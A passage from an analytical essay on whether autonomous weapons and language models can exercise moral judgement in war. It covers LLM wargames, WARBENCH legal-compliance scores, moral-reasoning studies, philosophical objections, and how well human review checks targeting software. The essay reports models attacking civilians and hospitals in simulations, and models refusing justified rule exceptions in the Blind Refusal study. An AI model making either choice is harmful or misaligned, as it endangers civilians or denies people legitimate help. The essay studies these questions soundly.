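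In each simulation, six countries could take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. If LLaMA used every turn fully, even its attacks on civilians were only about one action in 73. The attacks are still troubling because the list of actions offered airbases and warships as alternatives and identified the hospital as a hospital, so the models could not have mistaken it for anything else. In Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's terms, these look like moral mistakes rather than empirical ones. A model that nearly always refuses to help someone attack civilians may still choose to attack them when the choice is one item on a long list.

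Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic cases in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Three experts in military law turned the relevant legal rules into checklists. The table shows how often six of the models complied with the law when it constrained a decision. It also gives their scores for tactical quality, from 0 to 1, in open country and in cities.

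| Model | Legal compliance | Tactical quality, open country | Tactical quality, cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse in cities, where there are more civilians and the enemy is harder to identify. The most common violation was disproportionate force, at 38% of the total. Usually the models missed a legal constraint that applied, as one might expect if the hard part is seeing what matters. The researchers built legal dilemmas into the scenarios, so the best model's 8% failure rate is not an estimate of how often it would break the law in a real war.

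The last two models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop. They matter because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B to make it faster, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%, and it still took an average of 17 seconds per decision, longer than the five seconds they considered the limit for a tactical decision.

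The scoring also has weaknesses. The three language models that applied the experts' checklists to the answers were among the nine being tested. The proportionality checklist uses past cases to compare expected harm with military advantage, so a model with a high score has agreed with the experts' reading of those cases, which other experts might dispute.

Models can score much lower on legal tasks when the answers are less constrained. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested models on realistic human rights cases in which they had to find the legal issues, apply the law and propose remedies. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1. Human rights law differs from the law of war, so these scores are not directly comparable with those above, but they suggest that a score of 95% on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that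 a model can handle a whole case.

None of these experiments was designed to compare the models with officers doing the same tasks, so a compliance rate of 92% might be better or worse than that of a tired captain with a minute to decide. The experiments also used older models, and today's best models would probably score higher.

### Moral reasoning and changes of wording

Studies of everyday moral questions do compare language models with people. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

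That is an impressive result, but it measures how good the advice seemed to readers. People who write to an advice column also describe their problem and leave out most of what doesn't matter, whereas a soldier looking down a street has to work out what matters without such a summary.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. In standard moral stories, where the important facts are easy to find, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. In new stories that buried those facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. This is probably the best evidence for McDowell's side, because it concerns the ability to notice what matters rather than knowledge of the rules. But the finding is about particular models, some of which may only have needed better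 training.

The wording of a question can also change which choice a model recommends. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave the same dilemmas to models and to Americans. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so a model might say "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain. The people did not show this bias. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did, which could spare civilians if the action is an attack but harm them if it is a rescue.

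Irrelevant changes also affected the models' responses in the military tests. When Drinkall changed only the region of his simulated conflict, Gemini 2.5 attacked dual-use targets 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. The region made no significant difference to attacks on civilian targets. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the large commercial models refused to answer scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused those from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to make some models refuse questions about lawful conduct.

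Models can also follow rules too rigidly. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote requests for help breaking rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. The authorities behind the rules ranged from landlords to military commanders. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of the requests. Yet in 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

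Meehl's experts saw too many exceptions, whereas these models often identified a justified exception and still refused to act on it. That probably reflects how companies train chatbots, since a chatbot that helps people break rules can do a lot of harm. An arms manufacturer could train its software differently, but it would have to decide how readily a weapon should depart from its rules. A weapon that makes exceptions too readily could be more dangerous than one that makes none.

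DARPA has tried changing a model's priorities on purpose. Its In the Moment programme, which Turek managed, began with battlefield medicine. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a model must choose between treating an injured thief and someone who tried to stop him. By default, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When the prompt tells it to give weight to moral merit, it treats the other person first.

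In McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, 64 military medical staff chose whether to delegate to software adjusted to match particular human priorities or to an unadjusted version. They chose the adjusted version 85% of the time. Staff also trusted software more when its decisions resembled their own, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The study shows that software can imitate a person's priorities well enough to affect whom medics trust, but it doesn't show that those priorities are right. It also concerned whom to save rather than whom to kill, and the programme's next phase will address cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

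A separate DARPA programme, ASIMOV, deals with weapons directly. Seven contractors are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would handle it. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in DARPA's announcement (2024), "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA does not appear to have published any results. In the announcement, DARPA also treats obedience to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme, but such obedience would not protect civilians if the commander intended to kill them.

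### Is Ramos right that machines cannot judge?

Ramos rejects the view that more data and computing power will close the gap between machines and soldiers. He argues that a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't establish what the mechanism can achieve. A soldier's brain receives only electrical signals from the eye, yet the soldier can recognise a broom.

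The claim that algorithms "structurally cannot" judge what a situation calls for goes beyond the evidence if it is a claim about performance. Models without a programmed rule for every case complied with the law in up to 92% of WARBENCH's legal tests, and some outperformed ordinary people on standard moral stories. Their failures when facts are buried or questions are reworded are serious, but nobody has proved that these failures are permanent.

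Ramos is more persuasive about present-day close combat. A written scenario can state that a man has dropped his rifle, but a weapon would have to detect this from moving images, perhaps through smoke and within a second or two. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg failed at that stage, when its software kept changing how it classified her. Until someone compares soldiers and software on the same live sensor data, high scores on written questions are poor grounds for trusting a weapon in a crowded street.

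Ramos may also mean that nothing a machine does would count as judging, however good its decisions were. No test score could refute that, since a model with a perfect score would still be computing. If that is his objection, he needs to explain why a person's understanding should matter when a machine without it would make the same decision.

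## If a machine wrongly killed fewer people, would its lack of understanding still matter?

A machine's lack of understanding could still matter, but probably not enough to justify many extra deaths. Suppose an army's machines wrongly kill fewer people than its soldiers would on the same missions. Critics who predicted more mistakes would be wrong, but three objections would remain: that whoever kills must do so for the right reasons, that death by algorithm violates human dignity, and that respect for an enemy requires a relation between persons.

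### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat a fact as counting for or against an act.
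3. A computer has none of these.
4. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, and this counts against using it.

Premise 1 extends an old idea in just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. The tradition requires a state to go to war with the right intention, for instance to repel an invasion and not to seize an oilfield. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser apply the requirement to each soldier's acts as well. They borrow the example of a man who gives Mary flowers. He is being generous if he wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. If motives can change the moral character of a gift, they can presumably change that of a killing.

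Their main example is a sociopath who joins the army of a country under invasion. He is not a sadist, but he does not see harm to other people as a reason against doing anything. He likes following orders, kills a great many enemy soldiers, and never violates distinction or proportionality. They argue that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should also be troubled by sending a machine, which is equally unmoved by the harm it does.

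Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, doubts that the example shows this. In real life nobody could be sure that the sociopath would keep obeying the rules, and that may be what troubles us about him. A machine might provide that assurance. Zając also asks what the army should tell him. If it can only advise him to keep doing the same things but feel differently about them, the fault lies in his character, not his actions.

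That seems right about one soldier in a just war, but it is less convincing about a whole army of such men. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish between failing to screen out a few sociopaths and deliberately recruiting many of them. Many people would dislike deliberate recruitment even with a guarantee of good behaviour, but it is hard to know how much of that dislike would remain if they really believed the guarantee.

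Dombrovszki replies that the right intentions can come from someone other than the machine. Just war theory traditionally requires them of the leaders who start a war, and the chain of command makes commanders answerable for their orders. The right intentions of the commander who launches the weapon may therefore be enough. The Blog of the APA article similarly argues that autonomous weapons "inherit their goals from us". Dombrovszki adds that designers deliberately make the machine resemble the sociopath because armies want it to follow directions precisely.

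The point about designers explains the resemblance but doesn't show that it is harmless. The point about commanders is better, but it would also excuse the sociopath, since his commanders may have excellent intentions. Anyone who still objects to him must think that the reasons for killing held by whoever picks the target matter, apart from what the commanders intend.

Bombs and mines do not act for reasons either, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can answer that their objection does not apply to a bomb because it does not choose its victims. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because the ordinary one is too crude to choose anybody. They would still count the discriminating mine as an improvement because it would spare civilians.

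Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Skerker. In it they concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines. The Russian drone operators who hunted civilians in Kherson, for example, acted for reasons that were worse than having none.

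Most soldiers fall in between. Zając lists adventure, glory, wages, family tradition and a fascination with violence among the reasons people join up. He argues that a strict test of motives would disqualify most of those who fight for a just cause. The objection is therefore strongest against replacing soldiers who usually kill reluctantly and for good reasons, and nobody knows how many soldiers are like that.

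### Does death by algorithm violate dignity?

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to an object that has to be destroyed. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human being must make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. Put together, their argument is this:

1. Every person has an inherent worth, and an enemy who may lawfully kill him must still respect it.
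2. Respecting that worth requires someone who can recognise it to decide on the killing.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise it, and no person decides on the particular killing.
4. Therefore the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if it is lawful.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gives a demanding version of premise 2: whoever takes a life must first "truly understand the value of a human life". Zając replies that very few soldiers in history can have had that understanding while fighting, and that nobody could check whether they did. In his view, people have a right to certain treatment, not to certain thoughts from whoever is shooting at them. The law of war already sets out that treatment, for instance by protecting soldiers who surrender.

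He also answers Heyns by arguing that soldiers in combat mostly treat their enemies as threats, because the fighting seldom allows anything else. A machine with no need to protect itself might treat them better, since it could take more risks to capture them alive.

It is also hard to see what dignity a man gains from being shot by a soldier who despises him. The best answer available to Heyns and Asaro is that the soldier could have recognised the man's worth. We can condemn him for failing to do so, whereas it makes no sense to condemn a machine for lacking that ability. That difference matters, but more to those who judge the soldier afterwards than to the man he killed.

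A soldier who can recognise an enemy's worth may also show mercy and spare the enemy's life. Zając considers this argument from mercy the only dignity argument that is valid and does not reduce to some other objection. His example comes from the American Civil War. As the Confederates evacuated Richmond, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw their army escaping across a bridge and did not shell it. He said he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated men, and he hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week, some of the men he had spared fought his troops in some of the most desperate combat of the war.

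Grant could at least estimate the danger. A private who spares an enemy usually can't, and his comrades may be killed or wounded as a result. Zając infers that mercy by low-ranking soldiers probably does more harm than good on average, and that its loss would not justify a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. He has no figures for that average, and some spared enemies never fight again. But he is right that mercy carries risks, and that they often fall on people other than the soldier who shows it.

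Some opponents of the weapons also doubt that the case against them should rely on dignity. Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban, considers the risk to dignity one of many reasons for it, and not the most compelling. Zając goes further, calling it nonsensical to say that an act violated someone's dignity but none of his rights. That may be too strict. Mutilating a dead soldier's body cannot hurt him, but many people would call it an affront to his dignity without first identifying which of his rights it violated.

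### Respect between enemies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses the example of the corpse for his own argument. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, starts from a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat even their enemies in war as persons. Sparrow's argument has these steps:

1. An attack on an enemy must acknowledge him as a person, and must respond to something about him that makes him a target, such as the fact that he is fighting.
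2. Only another person can acknowledge him in this way.
3. When a robot selects the target, no person stands in that relation to him.
4. Therefore the attack fails to respect his humanity.

Sparrow acknowledges an objection to step 3. If the robot is only a tool, the relation could hold between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. The officer does not know exactly who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away, or a soldier who lays a mine. Sparrow notes that these comparisons may make people less comfortable with missiles and mines rather than more comfortable with robots. He also points out that defenders who praise a weapon for making complex decisions on its own cannot easily call it a mere tool.

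Skerker and colleagues suggest that Sparrow wrongly focuses on the attacker rather than the target. On their reading, Nagel cares mainly about why someone becomes a target. An attack respects a person if it responds to something they chose to do, such as joining the fighting, and not to their ethnicity or where they live. A good enough autonomous weapon could draw that distinction. Zając adds that almost all modern combat lacks personal relations, and he sees no reason to require the victims of an invasion to form such a relation with the invaders before shooting back.

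Sparrow's fallback argument is that using robots to kill people can be wrong because of what it expresses. Desecrating a corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, and custom partly determines which acts do so. Sparrow thinks most people see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. If they do, sending one expresses contempt, whatever the commander feels.

Zając objects that nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender, whereas a weapon that complied with the law would have to spare soldiers who surrendered. Sparrow could answer that customs need not be logical to have moral force. But he admits that an argument from custom is weaker than critics of the weapons would like, and that the public's revulsion might fade if robots became a familiar part of war. The argument therefore depends on what people think, which researchers can study.

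Skerker and his colleagues offer a replacement argument that does not depend on custom. They ask why soldiers on both sides may kill each other. In their model, each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers and gains permission to attack them in return. Nobody signs a contract to do this, but the model explains why an ordinary combat death wrongs no one. They argue that soldiers give up this right only to beings who can have moral duties, and that having moral duties requires understanding what a human life is worth.

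A commander therefore cannot pass his permission to a machine. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm, and a business executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. On this account, guns and missiles do not raise the same problem, because the soldier who fires them does the targeting.

This is probably the most careful version of the objection, but it has a weak point. Skerker and colleagues justify the contract partly on the grounds that it lets both armies do their jobs while limiting suffering. If machines limited suffering further, soldiers on both sides would seem to have good reason to extend the contract to them. Skerker and colleagues answer that only a being with duties can hold a permission. But the commander has duties, so perhaps he keeps the permission and merely uses the machine to act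 on it. This returns us to the question of whether the machine is his tool or his deputy.

The contract also has little bearing on wrongful deaths, because a farmer never gave anyone permission to target him. If a soldier or a machine mistakes him for a fighter and kills him, the killing violates the same right in either case.

### Heller, Schwarz and Renic

In the 2023 article that began a symposium in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Heller accused critics of autonomous weapons of idealising human soldiers. He argued that objections based on duty or dignity would forbid these weapons even if they spared civilians and reduced soldiers' suffering.

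Schwarz and Renic deny that they idealise anyone. They say that people wrote the laws of war for flawed human beings, but that those laws presuppose agents who understand what killing is. A machine has no experience of its own, no sensitivity to vulnerability, and no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Even a soldier with terrible judgement has all of these to some degree.

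Part of their dispute concerns reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into a place to find out whether the enemy is there. Heller cites it to show that soldiers also kill without knowing whom they are shooting at. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one. That is a good reply if the objection is about understanding, but the soldier's understanding doesn't make the practice any safer for a family hiding there.

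In his final response in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) asks his critics to choose between two positions. The first is a prediction that machines will never obey the law as well as soldiers do. He finds nothing wrong with this position, since evidence could change their minds. The second is to reject the comparison altogether and refuse the weapons even if soldiers killed more civilians. Heller asks whether the difference between human and machine errors would "matter to a dead civilian," and he considers this second position ethically problematic.

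He would allow an army to use an autonomous weapon only in the kinds of combat where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he says the state must show that it does. He thinks machines may outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never at close range in dense cities.

Heller then argues that the law has a "machine logic", because most of its rules depend on what people can see. A man in uniform is a target even if he has no intention of fighting, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller says that soldiers can follow the rules because they need not read minds. He allows some exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

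If the law requires only correct classification, a machine that classifies better will comply with it better, and on that point Heller has the stronger case. But morality may require more than correct classification. His charge about civilian deaths is serious but not decisive by itself, because the law already forbids some methods that might save lives. For example, an army may not pretend to surrender to ambush the enemy, even if the ambush would end a battle early and spare a town.

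Heller could reply that this ban saves lives in the long run, because soldiers who expected such tricks would stop accepting surrenders. Schwarz and Renic need a different kind of case, one in which the machine's lack of understanding is bad enough in itself that avoiding it would justify losing some lives, but they do not say how many.

### Ten deaths against six

Suppose human crews and machines could fly the same missions, and either would lawfully kill 100 enemy fighters. The crews would also wrongly kill ten people, and the machines six. An army that sends the crews because machines lack understanding accepts four extra wrongful deaths.

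The objections about reasons, dignity and respect apply to lawful killings as well as mistakes, so they cover all 106 people whom the machines would kill. Let w be the moral cost of having a machine decide on one killing, over and above the death itself, as a fraction of the cost of one wrongful death. The objection outweighs the four extra deaths only if

106w > 4, or w > 4/106 ≈ 0.038.

Someone who sends the crews must therefore believe that about 27 decisions by a machine are as bad as one more wrongful death. That number depends on how many fighters die.

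| Fighters lawfully killed | Total killed by the machines | Machine decisions that must be as bad as one wrongful death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 | 106 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 252 |

The last row is the easiest for the critic to accept, because it requires each machine decision to be only slightly bad. It also exposes a problem with adding up small wrongs. The 1,000 fighters die whether the army sends crews or machines, and all they gain from the crews is that a person chose them. Sending crews also leads to the deaths of four civilians who would have lived if the army had sent machines. Few people would let four civilians die to spare 1,000 fighters a slight that most of them would never know about.

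Bad human motives weaken the objection further. Suppose the crews carry out 50 of their 110 killings from hatred or indifference, and each of these is as bad as a killing decided by a machine. The machines then account for only 56 more such killings than the crews, so the objection holds only if w exceeds 4/56, or one-fourteenth. If the crews killed at least 106 people from such motives, no value of w would be high enough.

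Mercy has the opposite effect. If the crews spared five of the 100 fighters, they would kill 105 people in all and the machines would kill 106, although the machines would still cause fewer wrongful deaths. Whether the machines' result is worse depends partly on what the five spared fighters would do next.

Sparrow rejects this way of counting. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that we may reasonably demand perfection of human beings because they could always obey the rules. That is a good answer to the soldier's excuse, but a commander who knows what his crews are like must choose between ten foreseeable deaths if he uses them and six if he uses the machine. His crews' ability to obey the rules will not prevent the ten deaths. If neither number is acceptable, he should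 call off the attack.

Sparrow also does not think that the civilians' consent would settle the matter. One author has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that consent means little when the alternative is a greater danger from the same war. He is right that such a preference does not entitle anyone to attack them, but it is still good evidence about which attack they would rather face.

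### An objection that lives can outweigh

Purves and colleagues call the machine's lack of reasons a pro tanto reason against using the weapons, meaning one that always counts but that stronger reasons can outweigh. A promise works the same way. If you have promised to meet a friend and stop to help someone hit by a car, you do the right thing, but the promise still counts and you owe your friend an explanation.

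They take this view because they accept that other things matter too, including how many people die by mistake. Better engineering would not remove the objection, because the machine would still lack reasons for what it does. But if machines were significantly better than soldiers at avoiding mistaken killings, that could be a strong enough reason to use them anyway.

Machines must therefore save enough people, compared with soldiers, to outweigh the objection. Suppose w is one-fiftieth. If machines wrongly killed eight people instead of the crews' ten, they would save two, but the objection would count for 108/50, or 2.16, wrongful deaths, so the army should send the crews. If they wrongly killed seven, they would save three and the objection would count for 2.14, so the army should send the machines. Nobody can measure w, but it need not be enormous to matter when the two error rates are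 close. If the machines wrongly killed six, w would have to be nearly twice as large as in this example to justify sending the crews.

An absolutist would refuse to assign w any value, because they believe some acts are wrong whatever they prevent, such as convicting an innocent man to stop a riot. Nagel defended such limits on what people may intentionally do to one another. An absolutist about autonomous weapons could say that the army intentionally lets a machine choose its victims, while nobody intends the crews' ten mistakes. They would consider the four extra deaths terrible, but not a justification for using the machine.

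Absolutists often rely on the difference between killing people and failing to save them. That difference doesn't help them here, because the same army does the killing whether its crews wrongly kill ten people or its machines wrongly kill six. Their argument has to depend entirely on intention, and they have to hold that letting a machine choose is as clearly forbidden as convicting the innocent. They must also reject the machines even if the crews would wrongly kill 1,000 people and the machines six. An absolutist could avoid the choice by refusing to attack at all, which will sometimes be right, but that answer would be hard to give if the attack were the only way to stop a massacre.

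### Do people object even when machines do better?

Psychologists have tested whether people share the objection. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In one, about 240 Americans and Canadians read about a new car. Some read that a human driver would make its life-and-death decisions, and others that a computer program would. They rated how permissible this was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program.

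Other studies in the series found the same aversion to machines making decisions about parole, medicine and military strikes, even when people learned that the decision had turned out well. Participants' belief that machines cannot fully think or feel statistically explained part of this aversion, which closely fits the philosophers' objection. Describing a machine as more able to feel did not make its decisions more acceptable, but describing it as more expert did when the researchers made its advantage especially obvious.

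People may attribute one good outcome to luck, so they may respond differently to a lower error rate. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, is closer to the ten-against-six test. The researchers asked 999 Americans to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents. Most were initially hostile to the autonomous drone, but support shifted rapidly towards it when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

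The two results are compatible, because someone can consider a machine a less appropriate decision-maker and still choose it because it will kill fewer people by mistake. A person would answer this way if he saw the machine's lack of understanding as a reason against using it, but one that is easily outweighed.

But the choice of scenario affects such results. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that existing experiments rely almost entirely on Americans and often use terrorist targets, which may raise approval. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) similarly criticises an earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz found that opposition weakened when the weapons were more militarily useful, but according to the article, he tested only scenarios that favoured them and none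 in which robots malfunctioned or killed civilians.

People are also unsure whether the machine is a tool or something more. In *AI in the Sky*, participants judged whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when the strike might kill a child. Those willing to judge machines morally applied the same standard to an AI, an autonomous drone and a human pilot, and more than 80% said that each should launch, but they blamed people and machines differently. Psychologists at the University of Essex found that people blame a robot more for identical deaths when it is described as more advanced (*Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths*, 2024). This gives some support to Sparrow's suspicion that a sophisticated weapon seems to come between the commander and the victim, though it doesn't show that the weapon is a moral agent.

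Attitudes cannot prove that killing by machine is wrong, just as an aversion to vaccines does not prove that vaccines are harmful. Nor does a shift in favour of accurate machines prove that such killing is right. But surveys can test claims about what people think, and some of the arguments depend on such claims. Campaigners for a ban appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". They can cite an Ipsos survey in several countries in which about 61% of people opposed the weapons. But *Algorithmic Aversion?* also cites a survey in which 42% of opponents said they were worried about technical malfunctions, which better machines could address.

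Surveys are most relevant to Sparrow's argument, because he claims that custom helps determine what counts as contempt. Researchers should ask people whether using the machine would still be disrespectful if it made fewer mistakes. They should also ask people who might become its targets, because an American's view of how the United States should attack insurgents is weak evidence of what an Afghan villager would find insulting.

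## Does human approval supply the understanding that the machine lacks?

Human approval supplies understanding only when the person approving an attack knows something about the target beyond the machine's recommendation and has time to think about it. An officer who sees a location and a score, and has seconds to respond, adds very little understanding. A commander who sets careful limits before launching an autonomous weapon may exercise more judgement than that officer, but nobody then judges each death.

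Critics of autonomous weapons usually conclude that a person must control each use of force. In 2013 Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament group Article 36, called this "meaningful human control". Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with him, lists his conditions in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. They include a positive action by an operator, "adequate contextual information", and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. An officer can press a button and sign her name without understanding anything about the target, so her understanding depends mostly on the condition about information.

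### What the person approving has to know

Suppose software marks a man beside a lorry as a combatant and an officer must approve the attack. If she sees only his position and a score of 87 out of 100, she can reject the attack, but she cannot tell whether the score is wrong. To add situational judgement, she needs evidence that the software did not use, or a way of reading the same evidence that does not repeat its mistakes. A live video might show her that the man is holding a spade. She also needs to know roughly what the software tends to get wrong, and she must be able to refuse without getting into trouble.

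The officer who approves a strike presumably understands why a human life matters, which the software does not. But that understanding affects her decision only if she applies it to the man being targeted, and she can't do that without knowing what he is doing. Orwell spared a soldier because he saw him holding up his trousers, a detail that an officer looking at a map reference would not have seen.

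The people who approve targets often have little time to consider each one. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, uses AI to find possible targets and pass them to commanders. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an officer using it could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

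A fast pace does not prove that the officers are careless. Forty-five seconds may be plenty for a tank in an empty desert, particularly if analysts have already studied it, but it is too short to find out who a man is or why he is standing beside a lorry. More time is not always enough either. The crew in Kabul followed Zemari Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and still misidentified him. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Lavender reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

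### How often people accept wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias with a simulated military task. Their participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also young and had attended university. The experiment had four steps:

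1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times.
2. In each of ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.
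4. Participants kept their first answer or changed it.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are out of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public had an estimated 18.2% chance of switching to its answer and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

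Training may explain the cadets' better result, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

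Even with their low rate, the cadets would catch fewer than 92% of a machine's mistakes, because some would make the same mistake on their own and then be reassured by the machine's agreement. If cadets had classified aircraft as accurately as they did in practice, about 23 in 100 would have started with the wrong answer. Together with the eight who switched to the AI's answer, that means roughly 31 of every 100 machine errors would have got through, only about a quarter of them because of automation bias.

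People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that this was much more common than accepting bad advice. The 45% figure looks too high. They say they examined advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The "rejections" seem to include participants who already had the right answer and kept it.

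The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment that adviser was right no more often than the other one. An officer who relied on a manufacturer's assurances could make the same mistake.

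Knowing a little about AI may not help people judge its advice. In their original study, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew somewhat more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

All of these participants looked at pictures of aircraft, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The cadets were students earning a tiny amount of course credit. The results show that people accept some bad advice from machines even when they can check it themselves, but we cannot infer from them how often a tired officer would do so in a war.

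### When a human check lowers the error rate

Suppose software lists 1,000 people to attack, including 900 combatants and 100 civilians. A reviewer can cancel attacks but cannot add any. The table shows the results for four hypothetical reviewers.

| What the reviewer does | Combatants attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilians as a share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 900 | 100 | 10% |
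| Cancels half the attacks at random | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Cancels 80 civilians and 45 combatants | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Cancels 10 civilians and 270 combatants | 630 | 90 | 12.5% |

The reviewer who cancels attacks at random saves 50 civilians, but only because the army attacks fewer people. It could get the same result by tossing a coin. A reviewer improves the selection of targets only if she cancels a larger proportion of the attacks on civilians than of those on combatants. The reviewer in the third row does this, perhaps because she has video that the software did not use.

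The reviewer in the last row might be judging targets by whether they seem to be carrying weapons. She would then cancel attacks on fighters who have hidden their rifles and approve attacks on farmers whose tools look like rifles. She would still spare ten civilians, but her judgement about whom to attack would be worse than the software's.

A reviewer who can only cancel attacks cannot add civilians to a list, but the army may accept a longer and less accurate list because it trusts her to correct it. Suppose the army would have used a stricter threshold without a reviewer and listed 500 people, 20 of them civilians. With a reviewer, it uses the list of 1,000, which includes 100 civilians. She has to catch 80 of them just to bring the number down to 20, so even the good reviewer in the table would do no better than the stricter threshold. With a worse reviewer, more civilians would die than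 with no reviewer, although the army could truthfully claim that a person had approved every attack.

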